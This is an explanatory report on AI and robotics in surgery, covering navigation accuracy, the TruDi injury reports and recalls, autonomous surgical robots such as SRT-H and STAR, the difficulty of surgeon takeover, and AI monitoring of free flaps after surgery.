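Small errors from these five steps partly cancel out. If each step is typically off by 1 millimetre, independently of the others, the final mark is typically off by about 2.2 millimetres. An error of that size is acceptable for planning a skin incision but too large for a cut beside the optic nerve. The calculation assumes that no step has gone badly wrong. If the system has loaded the wrong instrument's shape, for example, the mark may be off by far more.

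Bone suits navigation because it keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, though the lower jaw moves against the skull and needs its own marker. Soft tissue is harder to track. The abdomen rises with each breath, and its skin slides over the muscle. Once the surgeon starts lifting a flap, a dot marking a vessel on the skin no longer lies above the place where the vessel comes through the muscle.

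### Overlays on the face and abdomen

Plastic surgeons have tried overlays on both bone and soft tissue. *Applications and challenges of artificial intelligence in plastic surgery imaging* (Yamin, Raquepo and colleagues, 2025) reviews several attempts. Zhu and colleagues laid 3D cutting guides over the surgeon's view during operations on eye sockets that were too far apart, and the bone cuts became more accurate. Qu and colleagues used navigation to place distractors, devices that slowly lengthen a bone, in patients whose faces were underdeveloped on one side. Their faces were more symmetrical afterwards.

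For breast reconstruction, the overlay shows the perforators. The surgeon can mark them on the skin, confirm each one with a handheld Doppler probe, which picks up the sound of flowing blood, and then cut towards the one she has chosen. Yamin and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Hummelink and colleagues in which 3D vessel mapping improved the choice of perforator and shortened the operation. Because a trial of this kind tests the mapping as a whole, it can't show how much of the gain came from software that found the vessels and how much from having a good map.

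The review doesn't give the size of any of these improvements, and some of its descriptions conflict. The text describes Zhu's work as eye-socket surgery, but the table lists it as jaw surgery. Flapbot, a program for checking flaps, is described as a chatbot in the text and a sensor-based model in the table. The original studies are a better source for anyone planning to buy such a system.

Augmented reality is a display method, although Yamin and colleagues also list it as a type of AI. It can overlay a surgeon's hand-drawn plan on the patient without any machine learning. More accurate bone cuts may therefore be good evidence that the display helps, without being evidence about AI.

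### Judging blood supply from a fluorescent dye

During flap surgery, the surgeon also needs to know which tissue is getting enough blood. She can inject indocyanine green, a dye that stays mostly in the bloodstream and glows under near-infrared light. A camera that detects the glow shows well-supplied tissue as bright and poorly supplied tissue as dark. In breast reconstruction, she uses the picture to decide how much of the flap to trim or to judge whether the skin left after the mastectomy will survive.

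Reading the picture by eye is subjective, but software can measure how quickly each spot lights up, how bright it gets and how fast the dye drains away. A simple program expresses the brightness of each spot as a percentage of that in a reference area. A machine learning model could estimate from the whole sequence of images which tissue will die.

The numbers are less exact than they look because they depend on which area the surgeon picks as the reference. Suppose a spot has a brightness of 40 and she plans to remove anything below 45% of the reference. The spot scores 40% against an area with a brightness of 100, so she removes it, but it scores 50% against an area with a brightness of 80, so she keeps it. The camera's distance and angle also affect the reading, as do low blood pressure, drugs that narrow the vessels and dye left over from an earlier injection.

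Training a model to predict tissue death has the same problem as the burn studies, because once a surgeon removes tissue, nobody can find out whether it would have survived. A model trained on her decisions copies them, including her excess caution. To learn what happens to dark tissue, researchers need cases in which surgeons left it in place, but surgeons will mostly do that when they expect it to live.

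Yamin and colleagues describe dye imaging as a tool surgeons already use in breast reconstruction, but they do not identify any of the 15 studies in their table as a test of AI on dye images. One of the studies used deep learning with sensors to detect poor blood supply in free flaps, which doesn't show that software can interpret a dye image well enough to decide where to cut.

### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

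A dispute in ear, nose and throat surgery shows how hard it is to find out whether AI guidance has caused harm. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* calls the two new features TruSeg and TruPath. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

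Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) brought the case to wide attention. In the about three years TruDi was on sale before the change, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, most allegedly after the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient leaked spinal fluid from the nose, another had a puncture in the base of the skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

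Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022 a surgeon in Fort Worth used TruDi while widening the opening of Erin Ralph's sinus with a small balloon. Ralph alleges in her lawsuit that the system "misled and misdirected" him and that she suffered a carotid injury, which led to a clot. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. In May 2023 the same surgeon used TruDi in the same kind of operation on Donna Fernihough. She also suffered a carotid injury and had a stroke that day.

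Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI partly as a marketing tool and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. It also alleges that the surgeon, a paid consultant to the company, had warned of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury.

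When Ralph's lawyers first went to court, they did not know the cause. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), an appeals court opinion, lists three explanations they were considering: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves, or a defect in the device. Her lawyer said the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The lawyers wanted to question Acclarent before suing, but the court refused because they had not shown that the benefit outweighed the burden on the company.

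Both suits were still ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an Arabic newspaper article on medical AI in court, reports that on 21 September 2026 the Fifth Court of Appeals in Texas rejected Acclarent's petition about disclosing blacked-out parts of documents. The petition was probably part of Ralph's case, since that court hears appeals from Dallas County, where she sued. The ruling was about access to evidence and did not find that the technology had injured anyone.

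### Why the reports cannot settle the cause

Reports rose from 8 before the change to 100 after it. Allowing for the longer period after the change, they came in roughly nine times as often. Reuters gives no figures for how many operations used TruDi in each period, so these counts can't show whether the rate of harm rose. If surgeons were also using TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed.

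A recall or lawsuit may also prompt hospitals to report events they would previously have left unreported. The FDA warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident, that many reports lack detail, and that reports alone are not enough to assign blame. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only a small share, at least 115, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

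Even a confirmed rise in injuries per operation would not establish the cause, because an update can change many things besides the AI. Investigators would need to know which software version was running, whether the surgeon was using the AI features, and where the screen showed the instrument's tip at the moment of injury. They could then rerun the software on the same scan and tracking data with the AI features turned off.

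The recall records are more specific. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) and RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) cover two recalls since the AI was added. Consumer Recalls USA's *Acclarent, Inc. recalls TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle* covers one from before that.

| Recall | Product | Fault | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI was added | Suction instrument with an angled tip | Calibration problems made the system show the wrong tip orientation | Three lots |
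| Z-0127-2024, begun September 2023 | TruDi software version 2.3.1 with certain curettes (scraping instruments) | The displayed position of the tip differed from its real position | 141 units |
| Z-0420-2026, begun October 2025 | Certain revisions of an instrument adapter, used with the patient tracker | The system might not meet its specified accuracy | 1,198 units |

The 2023 recall confirms that TruDi could show an instrument in the wrong place, and the FDA listed spinal fluid leaks and skull base damage among the possible results. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", which could mean almost any change to the program. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they installed version 2.3.2. Both lawsuits describe balloon procedures, so a fault limited to curettes doesn't obviously explain either stroke.

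All three faults affect how the system locates the instrument. Acclarent describes using machine learning for other tasks, labelling the anatomy and planning a route, so the AI may have had nothing to do with the misplaced tips. But the public records can't rule out that adding the AI disturbed other parts of the program, or that the AI mislabelled an artery and drew a path too close to that artery. Either could have contributed to an injury.

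### When the surgeon cannot see the tip

Surgeons usually notice when an overlay on the abdomen is wrong. If it shows a perforator two centimetres too far left, the surgeon hears nothing through the Doppler probe at that spot, or finds no vessel when she gets there. She loses some time and may damage a vessel she wanted to keep.

Deep in a sinus, the surgeon has much less to check the screen against. A thin camera shows her the surface in front of it, but the carotid artery lies behind bone. If the screen shows the tip of her instrument at a safe distance from the artery when the two are almost touching, the camera image may still look normal. She might notice that the bone feels wrong or that the view doesn't match the position on the scan. Otherwise, the first sign of the error may be bleeding. She also has good reason to trust the screen if it was right in her last two hundred operations.

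The surgeon can test the system by touching a landmark she can see, such as a bony ridge, and checking that the screen shows the instrument's tip there. The choice of instrument matters, because the fault in the 2023 recall appeared only with certain curettes and a test with the standard pointer would have missed it. The test is also a poor guide to accuracy several centimetres deeper, and it won't reveal a mislabelled artery. A fresh scan during the operation adds new evidence, but a second screen that uses the same tracking data does not.

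### What surgeons want from these tools

Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, surveyed 53 surgeons and trainees from 19 countries. They began recruiting at a course on keyhole surgery of the stomach and oesophagus, so the answers may not hold for plastic surgeons. Forty-two had never used AI tools while operating, and only one used them often. Yet 46 thought such tools could improve surgical performance, and 40 said they would be confident relying on one that had passed clinical validation.

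The team showed them still pictures from robotic operations with and without AI overlays, and asked how useful each kind of help would be on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Kind of help | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling the anatomy | 4.57 |
| Warning of structures at risk | 4.45 |
| Guidance from a model that combines images and language | 3.94 |
| Help with decisions | 3.51 |
| Recognising the current step of the operation | 3.36 |

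The surgeons mostly wanted help with seeing and were less keen on help with deciding, but the two are hard to separate during an operation. A surgeon who sees a nerve labelled on the left will cut on the right, so a wrong label misleads her just as bad advice would. Still pictures also don't show problems that would matter in use, such as a label that flickers or lags behind moving tissue.

When asked who would benefit most, 91% of respondents picked trainees and fellows, and 70% picked consultants. This makes sense because trainees have the most anatomy left to learn, but that also makes them the least likely to notice a wrong label.

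## During the operation: robots that carry out steps themselves

A surgical robot may copy a surgeon's hand movements, or software may work out the robot's movements from camera images and other sensors. News reports call both "robotic surgery", but the surgeon's job is different in each. She makes every movement herself when the robot copies her, but when software chooses the movements, she supervises (she is "on the loop") and has to notice a mistake before it does damage.

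### Robots that copy the surgeon's hands

Plastic surgeons already do microsurgery with robots that copy their hand movements. Symani, from Medical Microinstruments, and MUSA, from the Dutch company Microsure, help surgeons sew vessels that are very hard to join by hand, such as lymph vessels less than a millimetre wide. The robot shrinks the surgeon's movements and filters out her tremor. At a setting of ten to one, moving her hand by a centimetre moves the needle by a millimetre. She still chooses where each stitch goes and how tightly to pull it.

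This group also includes the humanoid robots described in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026). In two gallbladder removals on live pigs, a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, held keyhole instruments at the bedside while a senior surgeon steered it from a console. The instruments followed her hands with a delay of about 156 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 150 that engineers consider desirable. The team had to reposition or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. In the second, some bile spilled and the liver bled a little, which the surgeon controlled with suction and heat. No clip applier fitted the robot, so people clipped the bile duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments.

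In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed from a straight line by about 1.3 millimetres, and from a circle 80 millimetres wide by about 10 millimetres. These errors make this robot much too imprecise to join the vessels of a free flap. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, published earlier in the year, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) had the same model hold the camera while a surgeon operated on a sinus in a cadaver. A person steered the robot in that study too.

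Almost all the robots that hospitals use are in the copying group or close to it. Lee and colleagues put 42 of 49 cleared robots at level 1, but their count ends in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, puts most commercial systems at level 0 but gives no new count. The two sources mostly agree and differ mainly in how they grade robots steered from a console. The copying robots' share would probably be even larger if we counted operations instead of models. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites about 3.15 million operations in 2025 with one of these robots, the da Vinci.

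### Hair transplants with ARTAS

Plastic surgery has one of the few exceptions, a hair transplant robot called ARTAS. In a hair transplant, the surgeon moves hair from the back of the scalp, where it resists balding, to the front or top. Hairs grow in small groups called follicular units, mostly of one to three hairs. The surgeon cuts out each unit with a tiny round punch, which has to follow the direction of the hair under the skin to avoid slicing through the root. A session can involve more than a thousand units. The work is repetitive and tiring, and ARTAS does much of it.

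| Step | Surgeon and staff | ARTAS |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the scalp | Trim the hair, stretch the skin and position the robot | |
| Choosing follicular units | Choose the area | Finds the units with its cameras and picks which to take |
| Cutting them out | Watch, and adjust the depth and angle of the needles | Sets the angle, direction and speed of the punch, and cuts |
| Planning the new hair | Program where the grafts will go | |
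| Making holes for the grafts | Watch, or make the holes by hand | Can make them to the plan |
| Implanting | Implant by hand, or supervise | Can insert the grafts in newer versions |

The robot now does more of the operation. The first version sucked the grafts into a container and a person implanted them, according to Innolitics' copy of the 2011 regulatory summary. Restoration Robotics' *ARTAS System 510(k) Premarket Notification* describes a later version that also helps with implanting. In that version, the grafts sit in a cartridge inside the needle mechanism, and cameras and touch sensors control the puncture, according to Innolitics' summary of the 2018 clearance. Dermatology Times' *FDA OKs follicle-harvesting device* reports that an early clearance covered only men with straight black or brown hair. Dark, straight hair is probably the easiest for the cameras to find. Staff still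 have to trim the donor hair for the newer versions, according to *Comprehensive Review on Hair Loss and Restorative Techniques*.

In *A Comparative Study on the Application of Robotic Hair Restoration Technology*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the ARTAS robot with an experienced surgeon in 13 men in Shanghai. They randomly assigned one side of each man's donor area to the robot and the other to the surgeon, who used a hand-held motorised punch.

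| | ARTAS | Surgeon by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Usable grafts per 100 punches | 82 | 90 |
| Units discarded after extraction | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Hairs cut through | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Share of units with a single hair | 27% | 8% |

The paper reports that the difference in usable grafts was not statistically significant, which looks like an error. The surgeon did better than the robot in 12 of the 13 men, and running the paper's own test, a paired t-test, on its figures for each man gives a p-value of about 0.004. At these rates, 1,000 usable grafts take about 1,220 punches by robot and 1,110 by hand, so the robot leaves the patient with roughly 110 more small wounds.

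ARTAS discarded a smaller share of single-hair units than the surgeon did (30% against 39%), and very slightly smaller shares of two-hair and three-hair units. It still discarded twice as many overall because it took so many single-hair units, which a single bad cut can ruin. So the robot cut at least as well as the surgeon but chose its targets less well. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the surgeon could switch to a narrower punch for very fine hair, while the robot used one size throughout. In a 2016 study of 24 cases, cited by Zhu and colleagues, human involvement in choosing the units produced many more grafts with several hairs than random harvesting did. This suggests that the work would be better divided if the surgeon had more say in the selection and the robot did the cutting.

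After a year, Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods in regrowth or the men's satisfaction, and neither had caused an infection or excessive scarring. Thirteen men are too few to rule out uncommon harms. Results also seem to vary between clinics, since two earlier studies reported that ARTAS cut through only 5 to 7% of hairs.

ARTAS is fairly easy to supervise because a single mistake does little harm. If the punch goes in at the wrong angle, the patient loses one graft out of a thousand. The surgeon can review grafts in batches instead of checking every punch. If too many of the last fifty have damaged roots, she can change the depth before the next fifty.

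### SRT-H: one model for words, another for movement

Gallbladder removal leaves less room for error because the surgeon has to close and cut the artery and duct that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body without harming anything nearby. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), the engineer Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University divides the operation into three parts: separating the gallbladder from the liver, clipping and cutting the artery and duct, and taking the gallbladder out. His team's robot did the second part, placing three clips on each tube and cutting between them.

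*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2025) describes a robot controlled by two AI models. The first uses the camera images to write an instruction in ordinary language. The second turns the instruction and the images into movements of the robot's arms.

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) explains how the system handles mistakes. Each time, the first model produces an instruction for the next task, such as placing a clip, and a small correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also produces a yes-or-no flag, and the movement model receives the correction if the flag is yes and the task otherwise. Since both instructions are in plain words, a surgeon could also steer the robot by speaking a correction.

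Both models learned by imitation from the team's recordings of people steering a robot through the procedure on pig gallbladders outside the body. *ImitateCholec* describes more than 18,000 recorded demonstrations from 34 procedures, totaling about 20 hours, and splits the work into 17 tasks. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately started from a bad position, with a missed grip or a misaligned tool, and then showed how to recover. During training, the flag was on for these recovery demonstrations and off for the ordinary ones.

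Recovering from errors matters because small failure rates compound. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed 84% of the time. At 95% per task, that would fall to 42%. SRT-H completed the sequence without human help on all eight gallbladders not used in its training. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case, the clip applier was approaching both tubes at once, and the first model redirected it to one.

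Eight successes are too few to show that failures are rare. A robot that failed in a quarter of all procedures would still complete eight in a row about one time in ten. The tissue also came from dead animals, so it didn't bleed or move with breathing. But the robot still performed well when the team added red dye to imitate blood, which was not in the models' training data.

The robot was slower than a human surgeon, although The Robot Report describes its results as comparable with an expert's. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran the robot slowly so that people could step in, and that they compared it with only one surgeon, whose movements were less smooth than the robot's.

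Self-correction is limited because the same model raises the flag and chooses the next step. It can easily detect a missed grip because the gripper is visibly empty. But if it misidentifies the bile duct as the artery, it will clip the duct and may well not raise the flag.

### Live animals

Saeidi, Opfermann, Krieger and colleagues (2022) had already tested a robot on living tissue in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of bowel together. It tracks fluorescent markers on the bowel and waits for a pause in breathing. It then proposes two stitching plans, one with extra stitches in the corners, and the operator picks one. After each stitch, STAR takes a new picture, and if the bowel has moved more than 3 millimetres, it prompts the operator to approve a new plan.

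On artificial bowel, STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt and spaced them more evenly than surgeons did. The team then used it on four live pigs, and a surgeon sewed a fifth pig by hand for comparison. In the pigs, the operator also adjusted the robot's starting position and approved each firing of the needle for safety, so the robot was more closely supervised than it was on artificial bowel.

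| Pig | Time (minutes) | Stitches | Corrections | Pressure the join held (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 60 | 24 | 4 | 0.23 |
| STAR 2 | 56 | 17 | 7 | 0.12 |
| STAR 3 | 66 | 24 | 11 | 1.2 |
| STAR 4 | 67 | 21 | 7 | 1.2 |
| By hand | 26 | 21 | 9 | 1.2 |

In the pigs, STAR's share of stitches placed correctly on the first attempt fell to 66%. The surgeon's share was 57%, but only one pig was sewn by hand, so the comparison means little. STAR took more than twice as long as the surgeon, partly because planning took about 8 minutes and supervision about 10.

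All four pigs survived the week until the researchers examined them. As the last column shows, the hand-sewn join and two of STAR's joins withstood 1.2 psi, the highest pressure tested, but STAR's other two gave way at a fifth of that pressure or less. These results make it hard to accept Saeidi and colleagues' conclusion that STAR could match expert surgeons in making joins that don't leak.

The 2026 rabbit experiments by Yee and colleagues are closer to SRT-H because the robot learned from demonstrations. The team fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. The trained robot then operated on four others. In three of them, it grasped the appendix, lifted it, and cut it with an electrically heated instrument in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the controls of the arms. In the fourth, a safety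 program stopped one arm at handover because its joints were in a bad position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

The surgeon still had to press a key to move the robot from one phase to the next. The team had trained a model to detect from the video when to switch, but in the live operations its output matched the surgeon's decision only about a quarter of the time. In earlier tests on dead rabbits, it had jumped to the final phase within about 10 seconds. SRT-H's first model chose the next step well on gallbladders outside the body, but the rabbit results are a reason to wait for live trials before assuming that it would do as well in live surgery.

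Yee and colleagues also found that a common test of such models, how well they predict the surgeon's recorded movements, can be misleading. In one series of versions, the one that predicted best was also the most dangerous. As the predictions improved, the share of simulated runs in which the model pushed dangerously against the entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

None of these robots is close to sewing the artery of a free flap. When STAR's operator corrected a stitch in a pig, she moved it nearly 4 millimetres on average, more than the width of most flap arteries. In the nearest work on small vessels, a robot puts a needle into a vein instead of joining two vessels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning-Driven Autonomous System for Retinal Vein Cannulation*, tested a robot on veins in chick embryos as a stand-in for those of the human eye. It detected the needle's position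 and the moment of puncture with 85% accuracy. Robotic removal of tumours is also at an early stage. Most research systems have achieved only the first cut in the surface, according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026).

### Why it is hard to take over

Krieger describes the future surgeon as a supervisor who can always stop the robot and finish by hand. This protects the patient only if the surgeon notices that something is going wrong, stops the robot in time, and can carry on from wherever it stopped.

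A surgeon supervising a robot may see less information than the robot uses. STAR planned its stitches on a 3D map of the bowel, while its operator watched a flat video. The team considered the video sufficient for supervision, and seeing the patterns that the camera projected to build the map would have confused the operator. But one of the faults on the artificial bowel was a stitch that didn't go deep enough, and depth is hard to judge in a flat image.

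She also can't see what the robot is about to do. SRT-H's written instructions could help. If the screen reads "clip the artery" while the clip applier moves toward what she knows is the bile duct, she has a warning before the clip closes. Wang and colleagues, who sketched the robot assistant for operations through a scope, suggest showing detailed reasoning when the software's confidence is low or the surgeon asks for it. This keeps the screen uncluttered, but it fails when the software is confident and wrong.

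The surgeon also needs time to react. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a robot is sewing a flap artery when the needle goes off course and is 2 millimetres from the back wall of the vessel. If the needle catches that wall, the stitch will close the artery.

| | Surgeon alert | Surgeon's attention has drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the error | 0.8 s | 3.0 s |
| Decides to stop | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
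| Presses the pedal | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Robot comes to rest | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 1.7 s | 3.9 s |
| Needle travel at 2 mm per second | 3.4 mm | 7.8 mm |
| Needle travel at 1 mm per second | 1.7 mm | 3.9 mm |
| Needle travel at 0.5 mm per second | 0.9 mm | 2.0 mm |

Even an alert surgeon reacts too late to stop a needle moving at 2 millimetres per second. At 1 millimetre per second, she stops it just in time if she is paying attention. To protect the patient from a lapse in her attention, the robot would have to move at less than half a millimetre per second, which might remove much of the benefit of automating the stitch. A faster pedal or better brakes would save only a fraction of a second, because most of the delay is the time she takes to notice the problem.

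After stopping the robot, the surgeon still has to take over. The needle may be halfway through the wall, and she has to work out where it is, bring in her own instruments and decide whether to back the needle out or carry on. This takes longer if she has been sitting at a console away from the patient.

The surgeon's attention will drift because nothing goes wrong for so long. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot misplaces one stitch in 1,000, an artery takes ten stitches, and the surgeon does 50 free flaps a year. She would see one bad stitch every two years. By then she would have watched about a thousand good ones and come to believe that watching is pointless.

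A less reliable robot can be easier to supervise. In the pigs, STAR needed a correction on one stitch in three, so its operator had a reason to look closely at every stitch. If an improved version needed a correction on only one stitch in 300, its operator would be more likely to miss the error. The patient might still be safer overall, because there would be far fewer errors. But anyone who assumes that the surgeon would still catch the same share of them will underestimate the risk.

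Software can do some of the monitoring without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. In the rabbit experiments, a safety program detected the bad arm position before the robot touched tissue, and the heated instrument fired only if its jaws were closed and several other conditions held. These checks cover only the failures the engineers thought of, so the surgeon still has to catch the rest.

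A robot can be safer moving by itself than when a person steers it. Yee and colleagues measured how far each instrument strained against its entry point in the rabbit's abdomen. The robot never exceeded 0.84 millimetres when moving by itself. Every reading above the 5-millimetre safety limit that day came while a person was steering the arms.

Much of the research on robot assistants avoids the takeover problem by choosing easier jobs. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, all done in simulation, on models or on tissue outside the body. About 70% of the robots moved the camera. If a robot points the camera the wrong way, the surgeon notices at once because she was using the view, and she can stop cutting until it comes back. Krieger expects robots to take on suction and holding tissue next.

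## After the operation: AI that watches transplanted tissue

Until new vessels grow in from the surrounding tissue, a free flap depends on the artery and vein that the surgeon joined. The new vessels take 7 to 10 days to grow, according to *The Gemini Eye in Microsurgery*, a 2026 paper on video monitoring. *Clinical characteristics of free flaps for oral and maxillofacial reconstruction* (2026) describes 700 flaps, of which 69 had a circulation crisis. Surgeons saved about half of the flaps they reopened.

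### Blocked arteries, blocked veins and the clock

Nobody at the bedside can see a clot, so staff judge the blood flow from the skin of the flap. They look at its colour, feel its warmth and firmness, and press it to see how fast the colour comes back. In a healthy flap this takes 1 to 3 seconds. Rogoń, Rogoń and colleagues (2024), in *Flap Monitoring Techniques*, describe how the two kinds of blockage differ:

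| | Blocked artery | Blocked vein |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Too little blood gets in | Blood gets in but cannot drain |
| Colour | Pale | Purple |
| Feel | Soft | Swollen and firm |
| Colour returns after pressing | In more than 3 seconds, often more than 5 | In less than 1 second |

If staff are unsure, they prick the flap with a needle. A flap with a blocked artery hardly bleeds, while one with a blocked vein quickly bleeds dark blood. On dark skin, patches of darker colour appear instead of redness. Early changes can be invisible on any skin.

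Veins clot more often than arteries, and the signs of a blocked vein are easier to misread because a fast return of colour can look like good circulation. Kang (2025), in *Nurse-Led Microsurgical Free Flap Monitoring*, cites a study in which 40% of nurses recognised a blocked vein before a short course and 89% did afterwards.

Delay makes flaps much harder to save. Rogoń and colleagues cite a salvage rate that fell from 62% to 21% when staff recognised the clot more than 16 hours after it formed. In another series they cite, the average time to salvage was 127 minutes for flaps that surgeons saved and 192 minutes for those they lost.

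Hinzmann, Kalkan and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of Salvage After Re‐Exploration of Compromised Free Anterolateral Thigh Flaps*, studied 58 flaps on injured limbs that surgeons had reopened. The surgeons saved 9 of the 10 flaps reopened on the day of the original operation, 15 of 29 the next day and 3 of 8 the day after. The rate was slightly higher over the following two days, but they reopened only 11 flaps then. The figures count days since the original operation, not hours since the clot formed, so they can't distinguish clots found late from clots that formed late. The saved flaps were also more likely to have had a bleed, which may be easier to fix, but that difference could be due to chance.

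A monitor can shorten only the time between a clot forming and staff discovering it. If staff check every hour, the next check comes half an hour after a clot forms, on average. If they check every three hours, the average is an hour and a half.

### From the photograph to the operating theatre

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an Automated Free Flap Monitoring System Based on Artificial Intelligence*, built a monitor called FLAPMATE at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. It works in six steps:

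1. A phone fixed near the bed photographs the flap at set intervals, using its flash if the room is dark. If the flap is out of view, a message prompts the patient to move.
2. One AI model outlines the flap. The team had trained it on 2,068 photographs with hand-drawn outlines. The software then blacks out the rest of the picture, so that the colour of a bandage or bedsheet does not affect the result.
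3. A second model estimates the probability that the blood flow is abnormal.
4. If the probability is above 17.8%, the software alerts staff. Otherwise it waits for the next photograph.
5. A nurse or junior doctor examines the flap by hand.
6. The surgeon decides whether to reoperate.

The surgeon is in the loop for every reoperation, but nobody has to look at the photographs that the software calls normal.

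The examination after an alarm can also use up the time the software saved. *A remote monitoring system based on deep learning for real-time assessment* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule at the researchers' hospital in Shenzhen, where surgeons reoperated after two positive pinprick tests an hour apart, or one positive test after the patient had received an anti-clotting drug. If an alarm comes an hour early and staff then wait an hour for the second test, they lose the time they gained.

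### How accurate the monitors were

Much of this research reports accuracy on photographs, which vary widely in difficulty. For *Reliability of Postoperative Free Flap Monitoring with a Novel Prediction Model* (2023), Huang, Tsai and colleagues in Taiwan collected 805 observations of flaps from 176 patients. Their model classified these as normal flow, a blocked artery or a blocked vein with 98.4% accuracy. It relied most on differences in temperature and colour between the flap and the surrounding skin. Someone still had to measure the temperature, so the model would not have saved a visit to the bedside. Nearly a third of the observations showed a problem, a far higher share than on a ward, and the team balanced the groups further with artificial examples.

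The other Taiwanese study that year needed only a phone. *Quantization of extraoral free flap monitoring for venous congestion* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 1,761 photographs of 642 patients from one intensive care unit. The team built a program that looks only for blocked veins, using the earliest photographs, and tested it on later ones. In the last period, with 921 photographs of 122 patients, the program had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 95.3%.

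FLAPMATE covers both kinds of blockage. Kim, Lee and colleagues collected 12,395 photographs of 305 patients and tested the system on 5,506 of them. The system found 455 of the 500 photographs that showed a problem, a sensitivity of 91%. The paper gives higher figures, 92.9% for arteries and 97.5% for veins, but these leave out 28 misses in which the software outlined the flap wrongly. Those misses matter to patients as much as errors by the colour model. Many involved small flaps on fingers or toes, where the outline took in the neighbouring digit.

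The team had removed 1,283 photographs beforehand, including some in which bruising made the blood flow hard to judge. A monitor on a ward has to assess cases like these too. The test also used two surgeons' assessments as the correct answers, so it can't show that the software detects problems before a surgeon would.

In *Machine learning approaches overcome imbalanced clinical data for intraoral free flap monitoring*, Kim, Kim and Bai (2025) studied flaps inside the mouth, where saliva and blood often cover the tissue. They had 1,877 photographs of 131 patients, 10 of whom had vascular compromise. They reported an accuracy of 0.9867, or 371 of 376 test photographs. But labeling every flap healthy would be correct for 121 of the 131 patients (92%) and 352 of the 376 test photographs (94%). The program found 20 of the 24 test photographs of compromised flaps, a sensitivity of 83%.

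Even that figure is probably too high for new patients. The team had split the photographs at random, so pictures of the same flap could be in both the training set and the test set. When they kept each patient's photographs together, accuracy fell to 0.938, while labelling every photograph healthy would have scored 0.936. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, averaged 0.908 across photographs of healthy and compromised flaps, against about 0.904 for labelling them all healthy. These scores suggest that the program detected very few of the compromised flaps in new patients.

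The same team did better in a follow-up with the same 131 patients. *Deep learning-based ordinal classification overcomes subjective assessment limitations* (2026) sorted the photographs into normal, suspicious and compromised. When tested on patients it had not been trained on, the new program found 87% of the compromised flaps on average, but only 62% of the suspicious ones, which include the early cases that surgeons have the best chance of saving.

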